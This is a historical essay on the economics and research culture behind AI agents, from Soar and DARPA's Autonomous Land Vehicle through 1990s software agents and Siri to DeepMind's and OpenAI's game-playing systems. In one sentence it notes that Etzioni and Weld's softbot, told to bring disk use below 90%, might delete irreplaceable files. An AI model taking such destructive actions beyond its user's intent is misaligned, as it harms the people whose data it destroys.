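| Bottom row | 7 _ 5 | 7 6 5 |

From the starting position, the 6 can slide down, the 5 can slide left, or the 7 can slide right. If Soar has no rule for choosing among these three operators, they tie, and Soar sets up a subgoal to break the tie.

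Within the subgoal, Soar tries each move on an internal copy of the board. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile in its final place, −1 if it takes a tile out of its final place, and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 scores 1, and the other moves each score −1. Soar now prefers to move the 6, which resolves the impasse and ends the subgoal, so it makes the move.

Soar also learns a new rule from this. It traces which facts the result depended on and stores them as the rule's conditions. The new rule gives a score of 1 to any move that would put a tile in its final place, so Soar no longer has to try such a move to evaluate it. The rule doesn't mention the 6, because the number on the tile never affected the result. In one test, Soar examined 20 positions to solve a puzzle without learning and 15 with learning, because rules from the early moves helped with later ones. When it repeated the puzzle, it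 examined 10.

Newell and colleagues also rebuilt about a quarter of R1's functions in Soar, which allows a direct comparison with a commercial system. With no specific guidance on what to try first, Soar took 1,731 decisions to complete one configuration task. With learning switched on, it took 485, then 7 when it repeated the task. But ten handwritten rules about what to try first reduced the first attempt to 150 decisions without any learning. A company that already had specialists who could write such rules had less reason to wait for a program to discover them.

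The Soar researchers reproduced only part of R1 and stopped once they were satisfied that Soar could do the rest "if the effort warranted". That was enough to test an idea about intelligence, but DEC needed software that could configure every computer it sold.

### Soar's sponsors and its first users

Another edition of the same paper, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom's *Soar* (1987), names DARPA and the Office of Naval Research as sponsors. The Sloan Foundation also gave support, and the National Institutes of Health funded some of the computers the project used. Part of the Navy's money came from its personnel and training research programme. The paper describes the goal as general intelligence, though the sponsors may well have hoped for military uses.

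Newell and colleagues wanted Soar to be a general agent, but by 1987 they had built only a general problem solver. It chose its own steps without human input, but those steps changed only its own memory. They listed deliberate planning and interaction with an external environment among the major abilities it still lacked.

A practical use appeared in the 1990s with TacAir-Soar, which simulated fighter pilots in training exercises. This was a good first use for an agent because human stand-ins are expensive and mistakes in a simulation injure nobody. Laird founded a company, Soar Technology, in 1998 to build such systems. That was sixteen years after the first version of Soar, so the researchers probably didn't begin in 1982 because they expected this market.

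Soar's builders also kept developing it. According to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar has since gained reinforcement learning, memory for past events, and a system for spatial and visual information, and the project still aims at the unified theory of cognition that Newell proposed. Soar is better evidence for the research-culture explanation than Shakey is, because its builders kept the goal of general intelligence for four decades. But it is a weaker test of the builders' commitment if sponsors remained willing to fund that goal.

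### A billion dollars for Strategic Computing

DARPA was also running Strategic Computing, a much larger programme with specific machines in mind. It published its plan in October 1983. By 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion on the programme, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, which Nilsson draws on.

The plan had three main applications: an Autonomous Land Vehicle for the Army, a Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA picked one for each service to win their support. It also warned that it might change the applications, perhaps by replacing the land vehicle with an underwater one. Mark Stefik, who reviewed the programme in 1985, took this as a hint that the services "had better buy the whole plan".

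The Army hoped that such vehicles would eventually carry supplies, search for casualties and even fight. DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million over 42 months to build the first one, with help from Carnegie Mellon, SRI and others. A video camera provided pictures, and a laser scanner measured distances. Software found the edges of the road, built a model of the scene ahead, chose a path and steered.

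| What DARPA planned | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1985: follow a 20 km route by road at up to 10 km/h | 1 km at an average of 3 km/h in 1985, and 4 km at 10 km/h in 1986 |
| 1986: avoid fixed obstacles | The vehicle avoided obstacles on a road in 1987 and reached 20 km/h |
| 1990–91: cross open country, and drive among other vehicles at up to 90 km/h | DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988 |

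The vehicle's worst problem was vision. It could usually tell tarmac from the dirt beside it, but shadows, mud tracked onto the road by other vehicles, and autumn sunlight glinting off pebbles in the surface caused errors. DARPA had estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, at least 250 times what was available in 1983. In cross-country trials that began in August 1987, the vehicle moved at walking pace and completed about three-quarters of its runs. This was impressive as research, but an army using the vehicle to carry supplies could expect to lose or have to rescue about a quarter of its loads.

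The Pilot's Associate was closer to a tool. It would assess threats, suggest targets and revise plans for the pilot of a combat aircraft. It would take over some routine tasks, and fly the plane during a turn so violent that the pilot might black out. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas worked on it until 1992. Lockheed's developers said they had six expert systems working together in a realistic combat simulator by 1991, and claimed that nothing in the world had surpassed it. The Defense Department didn't install it in fighters, but the work led to a similar system for Army helicopters.

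### Whose demand was it?

The Navy's experience shows why a sponsor's demand can differ from a user's. FRESH, one of the battle-management systems, tracked the readiness of ships in the Pacific and suggested replacements for any that broke down. Staff estimated that it could do two hours of monitoring in a minute, but the Navy shelved it when DARPA's funding ended. Rin Saunders, an engineer on the project, later explained that FRESH duplicated the judgment of planners who did not intend to retire, and that in naval warfare "days are good enough".

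FRESH was a tool, so difficulties specific to agents don't explain its failure. DARPA wanted to show what expert systems could do, and the Navy compared FRESH with its existing staff.

There was more demand for a logistics tool called DART, which the armed forces used to help plan the movement of people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, claimed that DART had within months repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI, but he had an interest in saying so and the claim is hard to check.

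The Autonomous Land Vehicle began mainly because of sponsor demand. DARPA chose the machine, wrote the milestones and hired a contractor, whereas Shakey's builders had gone to the Pentagon with their own idea. DARPA also wanted the vehicle because its director, Robert Cooper, expected demanding applications to "pull" research on vision, speech and expert systems forward. But Roland found that the teams often improvised with existing technology to be ready for the next demonstration.

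Research culture played a smaller part at the start. Many laboratories were glad to work on computer vision, and Carnegie Mellon later built a series of self-driving vehicles called Navlabs. But some computer scientists opposed the whole programme and clearly didn't think that intelligence research required an autonomous tank. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that DARPA would judge research by its use in particular weapons, and argued that AI was unsuited to unpredictable, high-stakes situations.

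Civilian companies, meanwhile, were buying tools. They may have wanted agents too, but nobody could sell them a robot that reliably moved around a building. The economic explanation accounts well for the expert-system boom, because it predicts that companies will buy tools while agents are below the reliability threshold. It explains much less about Soar, which had no customers to satisfy, or about the land vehicle, whose sponsor could afford years of failures.

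### From the desert to paid rides

DARPA kept funding self-driving vehicles in the 1990s. In 2004 it tried offering a prize instead of paying one contractor to meet a schedule, with $1 million for the team whose vehicle completed a route of about 150 miles through the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck on a rock after 7.3 miles. When DARPA doubled the prize in 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 six completed a 60-mile course through mock city streets, where they had to obey traffic laws and deal with other cars.

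The prize money can't have been the main attraction for most teams. In 2005, 195 teams entered for a single $2 million prize, or about $10,000 each if all had an equal chance. Students and professors had other reasons to compete, including prestige and the pleasure of solving the problem. Car companies were becoming interested too. In 2007, General Motors worked with Carnegie Mellon, and Volkswagen worked with Stanford.

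Congress had wanted a third of military ground vehicles to drive themselves by 2015, but taxi passengers were the first people to pay for the technology in large numbers. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team in 2005. When he announced it the next year, he said the aim was to prevent accidents, save people time and cut carbon emissions. He didn't name a product, and Google was paying for the work with profits from its other businesses, so at this stage the project looked as much like patronage as investment.

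The project later became a separate company, Waymo, which began charging passengers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2018. In April 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's costs separately, but a single funding round in October 2024 raised $5.6 billion. Waymo limits its cars to areas it has mapped and tested, where reliability is easier to achieve than on the Army's open terrain.

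GM's expectations are better documented. It bought the self-driving start-up Cruise in 2016, and in 2021 it told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. A forecast this specific is strong evidence for the economic explanation.

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits. In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It moved the work to driver assistance for its own cars, including a system that steers on suitable roads while the driver watches and stays ready to take over.

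## Why did the software agents of the 1990s attract money and then fade?

Software agents don't need cameras, wheels or a clear road, so in the early 1990s they looked like a much cheaper way to build something that acts. In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1994) recommended the internet to AI researchers as a real and economically important setting where experiments cost little and avoided many of the difficulties of the physical world.

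### What people were building

Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory built assistants that learned by watching their users. An e-mail assistant might notice that its user always filed messages from a certain mailing list in the same folder, and then offer to file them there. The user set two confidence thresholds. The assistant made a suggestion when its confidence passed the lower one and acted without asking when it passed the higher one, so the same program could be a tool for some messages and an agent for others. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Maes expected her mail agent to become a product within about two years.

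General Magic, an Apple spinoff, developed Telescript, a programming language for agents that moved between computers. A user's device would send a small program to run on a distant computer and report back. This could save time on a slow connection because the two machines exchanged fewer messages, but the distant computer had to run a stranger's code safely.

Other agents were built for shopping. ShopBot sent test queries to unfamiliar online shops to learn how their catalogues worked. Kasbah, from Maes's group, negotiated prices. In her example from *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), you tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, start at $12, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until near the deadline. The group had tested Kasbah with 200 people and was preparing a trial across MIT.

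Etzioni and Weld's "softbot", short for software robot, was the most general of these systems. In their example, a user fills in a form asking it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The softbot translates the form into a logical goal: Mitchell must receive every budget memo that doesn't contain the word "draft".

The softbot first has to identify Mitchell. Its records may include only one Mitchell at CMU, but there could be others, so it runs a command that lists them all. If there are several, it prompts the user to choose one. If the user had left out CMU, the softbot would have estimated how much work it would take to search the whole internet for Mitchells and prompted the user for a workplace or city instead.

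Next the softbot plans the delivery. Like Shakey's planner, it has a description of what each action requires and achieves. Sending e-mail requires an address, which a directory service called netfind can supply if the softbot knows the person's name and institution. If it doesn't know the institution, it can search for a technical report by that person and find the institution there. If one service is down, it tries another route.

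Somebody had to write a description by hand for every service the softbot used. The planner could also do harm. Given the goal of bringing disk use below 90%, it might delete irreplaceable files. Etzioni and Weld had ideas for preventing such harm but hadn't implemented them.

### General Magic and Firefly

General Magic became an independent company in May 1990. Over the next three years it recruited Apple, Sony, Motorola, AT&T, Philips and Matsushita as investors and licensees, according to the trade newsletter Pen-Based Computing. When it applied to sell shares to the public in December 1994, it had fifteen partners. Pen-Based Computing's *General Magic Ventures into the Public* (1995) reports that Apple would keep 12% of the company, and AT&T, Motorola and Sony 7.4% each.

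In February 1995 General Magic offered 5.5 million shares at $14, or $77 million in total, though some later accounts say it raised $96 million. Pen-Based Computing's *A Peek at General Magic's Public Offering* (1995) quotes the prospectus's statement that there was "currently no established market" for the handheld communicators its software ran on. The company expected no profit for at least several years, and its partners had no contractual obligation to develop or sell anything. Investors were betting on future customers, as the economic explanation predicts, but they were investing in a whole system of devices, software and networks in which agents were only one part.

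In 1994, AT&T opened PersonaLink, a network for Telescript agents and the only commercial online service to use the language. It had attracted little business by April 1996, when the Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996) that AT&T was considering closing it. AT&T closed it later that year. In the third quarter of 1996, General Magic lost $12.4 million on revenue of $0.8 million, a quarter of its revenue a year earlier (General Magic, 1996). It cut its staff from about 280 to 200 and adopted internet standards in its products.

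Market forecasts had been much more optimistic. In their 1995 survey of agent research, Wooldridge and Jennings quoted a prediction by the consultancy Ovum that the industry would be worth $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. Another version of Ovum's forecast gave $3.9 billion for just the United States and Europe, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995. A third forecast gave $2.6 billion, up from $37 million in 1994. The two starting figures are a year apart but differ by a factor of nearly 13, so the forecasters probably weren't counting the same products.

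A year before the deadline, Hyacinth Nwana and Divine Ndumu of British Telecom's laboratories still couldn't tell who would make money from agents, or how. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, they wrote that most start-ups selling personal and information agents were losing money. They doubted there was a core agent product, because the companies mostly sold additions to some other service.

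Firefly, which Maes co-founded, was one of the companies they had in mind. It recommended music and films by collaborative filtering, which finds people whose ratings resemble yours and suggests what they liked. Internet News' *Microsoft to Acquire Firefly* (1998) reported that Firefly's performance hadn't always met expectations and that analysts doubted it could continue without new money. Microsoft bought it in April 1998 for an undisclosed price, which reports put at under $40 million. In its announcement (1998), Microsoft called Firefly a "privacy technology leader", and Firefly's technology became Passport, a service for signing in to websites.

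Recommendation itself survived in online shops, where it helps people choose and leaves the buying to them. Price and product comparison also survived. When Microsoft bought the comparison service CompareNet, more than 1.5 million people a month were using it (Microsoft, 1999). Etzioni's group also moved in this direction with MetaCrawler, one of the softbot's successors, which sent a query to several search engines and combined the results.

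### Did papers or investment rise first?

| | Research | Business |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–93 | Work on the softbot begins in 1991 | General Magic starts up and signs its first large partners |
| 1994 | *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, publishes a special issue on agents | PersonaLink opens |
| 1995 | Wooldridge and Jennings publish their survey; first international conference on multi-agent systems | General Magic sells shares to the public |
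| 1996 | First conference on practical applications of agents | PersonaLink closes; General Magic cuts staff |
| 1997–98 | First Autonomous Agents conference; a new specialist journal | Microsoft buys Firefly |

Research on agents began more than fifteen years before 1994, well before the first investments. But large companies put money into General Magic before publications and conferences surged. Nwana and Ndumu date that surge to 1994 and connect it with the arrival of the World Wide Web, which also gave companies a reason to be interested in agents.

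This order of events fits poorly with a simple version of either explanation. The boom in papers came too late to have persuaded Apple or Sony to invest. Academic interest can't have depended entirely on commercial success, since researchers founded another conference and a journal after PersonaLink had closed. Much of the softbot's funding came from the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, which didn't need it to sell.

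### What the academics delivered

Many researchers built agents around beliefs, desires and intentions, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the results it would like, and intentions are the desires it has committed to pursuing. For example, a travel agent program might desire a cheap trip and an early arrival, and believe that a morning flight has seats. Once it intends to use that flight, it arranges the taxi and hotel to fit, instead of comparing every flight again whenever a price changes. It reconsiders if the airline cancels the flight or the traveller no longer wants to go. This saves computation, but an agent that commits too firmly will miss a better option.

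Researchers wrote a lot of formal logic about such agents. Nwana and Ndumu thought that much of it, when done for its own sake, was "half-baked, hollow and impractical". They could name hardly any multi-agent systems in real use. One was an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport, but they hadn't heard of any recent progress with it. They knew of hundreds of experimental systems for building travelling agents, but no clear application that needed such agents.

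They used a business trip from England to the United States to show what was missing. A traveller's software agent would have to find the airlines' and hotels' computers, exchange messages with them, and agree with them on what the words meant. "First leg", for instance, means one thing in an itinerary and something else elsewhere. The agent would then have to plan the journey and watch for strikes or bad weather. Researchers had made good progress on planning, mostly with methods from before 1994, but had largely neglected the rest.

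Nwana and Ndumu also thought that Maes's original idea had narrowed. An assistant that watches someone use a spreadsheet and helps at the right moment has to understand both the software and the person's intentions. The programs that followed mostly used a profile of the user's tastes to recommend things on the web.

Nwana and Ndumu shared the priorities of an industrial laboratory and built agent software themselves. They accepted that academics should be free to do research for its own sake. But their complaint is strong evidence that a research community can keep producing agents, or at least papers about them, with very little pressure from customers. They expected this to change, because "where there are financial imperatives, the research will follow".

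### Control or delegation?

In 1997 Maes debated Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland at two conferences. Shneiderman was the leading advocate of direct manipulation, in which people work by pointing at things on a screen and see the result at once. The announcement for the second debate, at CHI 97, summarised his side's claim that most people want "control and a sense of accomplishment" and that autonomous agents provide neither.

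Shneiderman demonstrated FilmFinder, which displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type until a few were left. He also showed records of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long officials took to decide on their treatment. A strange line of dots turned out to represent young people arrested for drug possession in one county on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern a person might notice.

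Maes replied that a better interface doesn't help with a job you would rather not do. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still take it to a mechanic. The web was too large and disorderly to display like a film collection, its new users had little training, and they had more to keep track of every year. She argued that overloaded people eventually have to delegate.

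Shneiderman and Maes were partly talking about different users. Shneiderman's examples involved professionals with well-organised data, while Maes was thinking of people who used the web for a few hours a week. They also disagreed less than advertised. Maes said that agents still needed good conventional interfaces, and that users had to be able to understand and overrule them. Shneiderman liked Firefly and had no objection to clever algorithms "below the table", as long as what the user saw was predictable. When he searched Firefly's website for agents, he found only that the company used to be called Agents, Inc.

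Neither side could show what people would pay for. Shneiderman called for tests with real users doing real tasks, but two years later Nwana and Ndumu still found almost none for personal agents. Firefly's popularity with both sides doesn't settle the question, because someone who clicks on a recommended film has let the software do the search but still chooses what to watch.

### Why did they fade?

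Researchers knew from the start that unreliability was a problem. At AT&T's Bell Laboratories, Kautz, Selman and colleagues (1994) tested agents that arranged a visitor's schedule, and they listed reliability as one of the crucial requirements for putting agents to use. Maes thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right, so she chose tasks where a mistake would do little harm, such as suggesting a web page.

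This was sensible, but an agent has to be more reliable to be worth using on small tasks. In the earlier example, an unchecked agent that cost 5 to run had to succeed 78% of the time to beat a tool. If the value of the task, the cost of the person's time and the damage from a failure are all ten times smaller but the agent still costs 5, the threshold rises to 96%. Even if a failure does no damage beyond the lost task, the threshold is 90%. An agent that bargains over $3 on a used CD also has to take almost no effort to use.

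Agents were harder to make reliable because the web lacked the infrastructure they needed. Web pages were designed for people to read, so a shopping agent had to pick the price out of the layout, and a redesign could break it. Shops had little reason to help a program that sent their customers to a cheaper rival. Websites also had no shared vocabulary for products or journeys. A comparison site had the same difficulties, but its staff could correct the data, and a visitor who saw a wrong price could check it before buying.

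Demand is the hardest of the three causes to judge. Customers might have rejected PersonaLink even if its agents had worked perfectly, because they had to buy into a closed network, with devices such as Sony's $800 Magic Link, just as the web was opening up. General Magic's later service, Portico, was supposed to filter messages, answer calls and book appointments, but the company closed in 2002. Few people seem to have wanted the agents that companies could supply. Missing infrastructure was probably the biggest reason those agents were so limited, since it also explains much of their unreliability.

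### From CALO to Siri

DARPA returned to software assistants in 2003 with CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. SRI, where Shakey was built, led the five-year project and coordinated researchers from many universities. CALO was meant to organise a person's e-mail, meetings and tasks, and to improve by learning from its user. DARPA hoped such assistants would help military staff manage information, so the demand again came from a sponsor, in a field where commercial investors had recently lost money.

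SRI set up a company called Siri in 2007 to bring some of this work to consumers. Its iPhone app, which came out in February 2010, could reserve a restaurant table or order a taxi in response to an ordinary sentence. It worked through other companies' online services. Many of these now had interfaces designed for programs, which the softbot's builders had lacked.

Apple bought Siri two months later and built it into the iPhone 4S in 2011. Siri could act on a user's commands, but mostly in single steps, such as setting an alarm, sending a dictated message or looking up the weather. It didn't manage an inbox, or plan a trip and rearrange it when a flight was late. Better infrastructure had made short tasks possible, but longer ones still required an assistant to understand an open-ended request and make a series of sound decisions. Two of Siri's founders, Dag Kittlaus and Adam Cheyer, left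 Apple and started Viv to build an assistant that could handle more complicated requests by combining several services. Samsung bought Viv in 2016.

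## Why did DeepMind and OpenAI train game-playing agents before they had products?

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, wanted agents that would learn what to do by trial and error, whereas Siri's developers had decided in advance which services it could use and what it could do with them. Both labs started with games, though no customer was paying for a program that could play them. This looks like good evidence for the research-culture explanation, but both labs also needed a lot of money, and some of their funders expected a return.

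### How a program learned to play Atari

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The network received only the screen image, changes in the score, a list of possible joystick actions and a signal when the game ended, with no description of objects such as balls or spaceships.

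The researchers shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave the network the last four at once, since a single picture doesn't show which way a ball is moving. For each possible action, the network estimated the total reward that would follow from taking it and then playing as well as possible. To play, the program took the action with the highest estimate.

At first these numbers are meaningless. The network improves them by making its estimates consistent with one another, using this rule:

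Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. The immediate reward is r, and s′ is the next situation. The "max" selects the best action available in s′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones.

In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose moving the paddle left scores nothing now but puts it where the best next action has a value of 5. If γ is 0.9, moving left should be worth 0 + 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. If the network's estimate was 3, training adjusts it slightly towards 4.5. Over millions of adjustments, the value of hitting a brick spreads back to the earlier movements that made the hit possible.

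The program also had to try actions that didn't look best. It began by choosing at random, and the researchers reduced the share of random choices to 10% over the first million frames. They stored the most recent million frames and trained the network on random samples from them. Without random sampling, a network that preferred moving left would have learned almost entirely from the left side of the screen. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that a later version played much worse without the stored frames. That version also calculated its targets from a frozen copy of the network, updated only periodically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this stopped the targets from shifting every time the network was adjusted.

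Scores vary widely between games, so Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in training as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings for all seven games, but it also meant the program treated large and small rewards alike. It still beat earlier learning methods on six games and an expert human player on three. The 2015 version played 49 games, beating earlier methods on 43 and reaching more than 75% of a professional tester's level on over half. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel at one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

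The network was simple. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it had fewer layers than most networks then used for supervised learning. It was new for one program to learn such different games from the screen alone. The program was clearly an agent, since it took thousands of actions without anyone's approval, but it could lose any number of games and start again.

### Harder games and much more practice

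| System | Result | Experience in training |
|---|---|---|
| Atari network, 2015 | Over 75% of a professional tester's level on more than half of 49 games | About 38 days of play per game |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 | About 30 million positions from human games, then games against itself |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | Beat two *StarCraft II* professionals 5–0 each; a later version outranked 99.8% of active players | Up to 200 years of play per agent for the first version |
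| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Beat the world champions at *Dota 2* 2–0 | About 45,000 years of play in ten months |

AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched through possible continuations before choosing. *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* are harder than Go in some ways, because players can't see the whole map, they act many times a minute, and a decision may only pay off much later. OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in *Dota 2* and, like AlphaStar in *StarCraft II*, learned largely by playing against copies of itself.

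Computers can simulate 45,000 years of *Dota 2* in ten months by running many games at once, faster than people play them. But nobody had a simulator of a workplace, such as an insurance office, that modelled customers, colleagues and suppliers accurately enough for an agent to practise in. Success at games therefore didn't bring these laboratories much closer to an agent that a business could use.

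### Why choose games?

DeepMind's founders chose learning by acting before they had any results. Shane Legg had already published his formula for intelligence, and Demis Hassabis had designed video games and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of the company, quotes its business plan, which dismissed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed". Hassabis later told Mallaby that he used to wonder how much a machine could learn by reading all of Wikipedia. He thought it would learn a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass smashes or what it feels like to pick one up. He believed a machine had to act, either as a robot or in something like a game.

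The explanation comes from interviews long after the event, but the business plan supports the research-culture account because it shows that a particular theory of intelligence influenced what the company planned to build. DeepMind was still describing its work in similar terms in December 2016. *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) divided the company's research programme into designing more capable agents and building more complex environments for them.

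In June 2016, OpenAI founders Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk published the lab's technical goals. They wanted to measure progress by "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" in many environments (OpenAI, 2016). Apart from the mention of a user, this is almost Legg and Hutter's definition. The founders also planned a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could carry out complex spoken or written instructions, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. They chose these projects for their potential to improve the measure and didn't name a customer for any of them.

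Games also had a practical advantage over tasks like answering e-mail, because a score or a winner makes progress easy to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), written mostly at DeepMind with Legg as a co-author, makes this point and describes games as a benchmark on the way to tasks such as ordering food, writing software and running a business. It claims that reinforcement learning could in principle cover essentially all economically valuable work on a computer. So by 2018 some researchers who believed in agents were also thinking about their potential economic value.

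Games also helped DeepMind raise money. According to The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future*, Mallaby thinks a program that mastered *Space Invaders* was bound to appeal to potential investors, who had grown up with Atari. So the same demonstration could be an experiment, a benchmark and a sales pitch.

### What DeepMind told its investors

In December 2010 Peter Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to The Breakdown. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hal Hodson, gives Thiel's share as £1.4 million out of £2 million, roughly the same sum. Hassabis had few other sources of money. Britain's public research funders gave him nothing, according to Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) of Mallaby's history. Another early investor, David Gammon, agreed to invest only after Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had explained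 the idea to Gammon's wife and three sons.

Accounts differ on what these investors could expect. The Breakdown states that Hassabis had no thought of developing a product that might earn them a return. Hodson reports that Hassabis had sketched a business model in which DeepMind would design games to pay for its research. Neither source is ideal. Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, who may want to be remembered as a pure scientist, while most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous. But even in Hodson's version, DeepMind would have sold games to fund its work on agents, rather than selling agents that did customers' work.

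Some investors had motives besides profit. Thiel said in 2009 that he worried advanced AI would arrive too slowly, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. One early backer described the aim as "finding God's algorithm", according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds research on the dangers of AI, has written that his fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

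*Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, reports, however, that by late 2012 Thiel considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. His fund then withdrew a promised $10 million from a round meant to raise $65 million, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll before Hassabis found a replacement.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson or $650 million according to The Breakdown. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. Investors can make a fortune from a company whose agents have no customers if a richer company wants the people who build them. The sale weakens any argument that investment without a product must be patronage, though it doesn't show that Thiel expected such a sale in 2010.

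Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did. Hassabis turned it down because he doubted that Mark Zuckerberg considered AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he mainly wanted Google's computing power. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had told him that he could spend his career trying to build a company like Google, or use Google's resources to build general intelligence now. Hassabis chose the buyer that offered more for science, and he still made $136 million from the sale.

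### What Google got for its money

After Google bought DeepMind, Kumaran and Hassabis suggested that technology like the Atari system might one day let someone ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. They gave no date, price or evidence of demand. Google didn't need a more specific plan because search advertising funded the company.

DeepMind's UK accounts show how large those bills became:

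| Year | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | £282 million loss |
| 2018 | £103 million | £470 million loss |
| 2019 | £266 million | £477 million loss |
| 2020 | £826 million | £44 million profit |

DeepMind's staff alone cost £200 million in 2017. Its revenue came mainly from work for other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, including in 2020, when it reported its first profit. Because Alphabet was both the owner and the main customer, the prices DeepMind charged are weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. At least until 2019, the accounts fit the research-culture explanation, in which a company funds agents with profits from another business. They can't show whether Alphabet had begun to get its money's worth in 2020.

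Hodson also found that Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, was sympathetic to DeepMind and had once said that he built Google only so he could found an AI company. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, was stricter with units that lost money, and AI researchers privately wondered whether DeepMind would be next.

Hospitals were one possible source of outside income for DeepMind. From 2016 it developed Streams, which was supposed to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse and earn a fee based on its performance. By the end of 2017 Suleyman had signed agreements with four large hospitals. Unlike the agents in DeepMind's best-known research, Streams was a tool that gave doctors information and left treatment to them.

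### Cooling and recommendations

In DeepMind's work on Google's data centres, an agent replaced a tool for an ordinary business reason. In 2016 DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, because Google was already using algorithms to run its data centres efficiently before DeepMind existed.

The 2016 software recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and applied. They found that this took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar savings without that work. By 2018 the software was adjusting the cooling itself, within safety limits and with operators able to take over. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%.

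The economic explanation predicts this sequence, because the tool worked, carrying out its advice was tedious, and Google could limit the damage from a mistake. But the system drew less on the Atari work than one might expect. It used networks trained on past sensor readings to predict how different settings would affect energy use. That is much closer to supervised learning than to millions of rounds of trial and error, which would be too risky to run on a working data centre.

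YouTube did use reinforcement learning. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites its change from predicting the next video to a method called REINFORCE as a case of agents replacing tools. A predictor estimates what a viewer will watch next. REINFORCE raises the probability of recommendations that earned more reward, which can include later viewing. A video that fewer people would click on might therefore rank higher if it tended to keep viewers watching.

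Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, which was separate from DeepMind, said in 2019 that using reinforcement learning to recommend videos had increased views across YouTube by nearly 1%. Recommendation was a good place to start selling the benefits of reinforcement learning because even a small improvement is valuable on a site that size, and a bad recommendation does little harm when the viewer can ignore it.

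Neither use explains why DeepMind spent years on Go and *StarCraft II*. Digitopoly criticizes Mallaby's history for including little about how the company's discoveries reached Google's services. It also points out that IBM lost billions trying to turn Watson into a business after it won *Jeopardy!* IBM's losses gave Google good reason to know that a famous victory might not lead to a product.

### What OpenAI promised

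OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, so its donors could not expect a profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". MIT Technology Review reported a year later that wealthy technology investors had "contributed" a billion dollars, but most of this was only pledged. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

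This is the clearest example of patronage among these funders, although some donors also wanted to prevent Google from controlling the most powerful AI. The cost of computing soon strained the arrangement. After an OpenAI program beat leading *Dota 2* players one-on-one in August 2017, Musk wrote in an e-mail that the result was "the triggering event" for the lab's next step. He and the other founders were then discussing a for-profit company. Early in 2018 Musk forwarded a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and use it as a "cash cow". OpenAI chose which of these e-mails to publish during its legal dispute with Musk, so they come from one side, but they are better evidence than recollections. They show that success at a game led the founders to seek more money to build general intelligence, and they contain little sign that anyone wanted to buy a game-playing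 agent.

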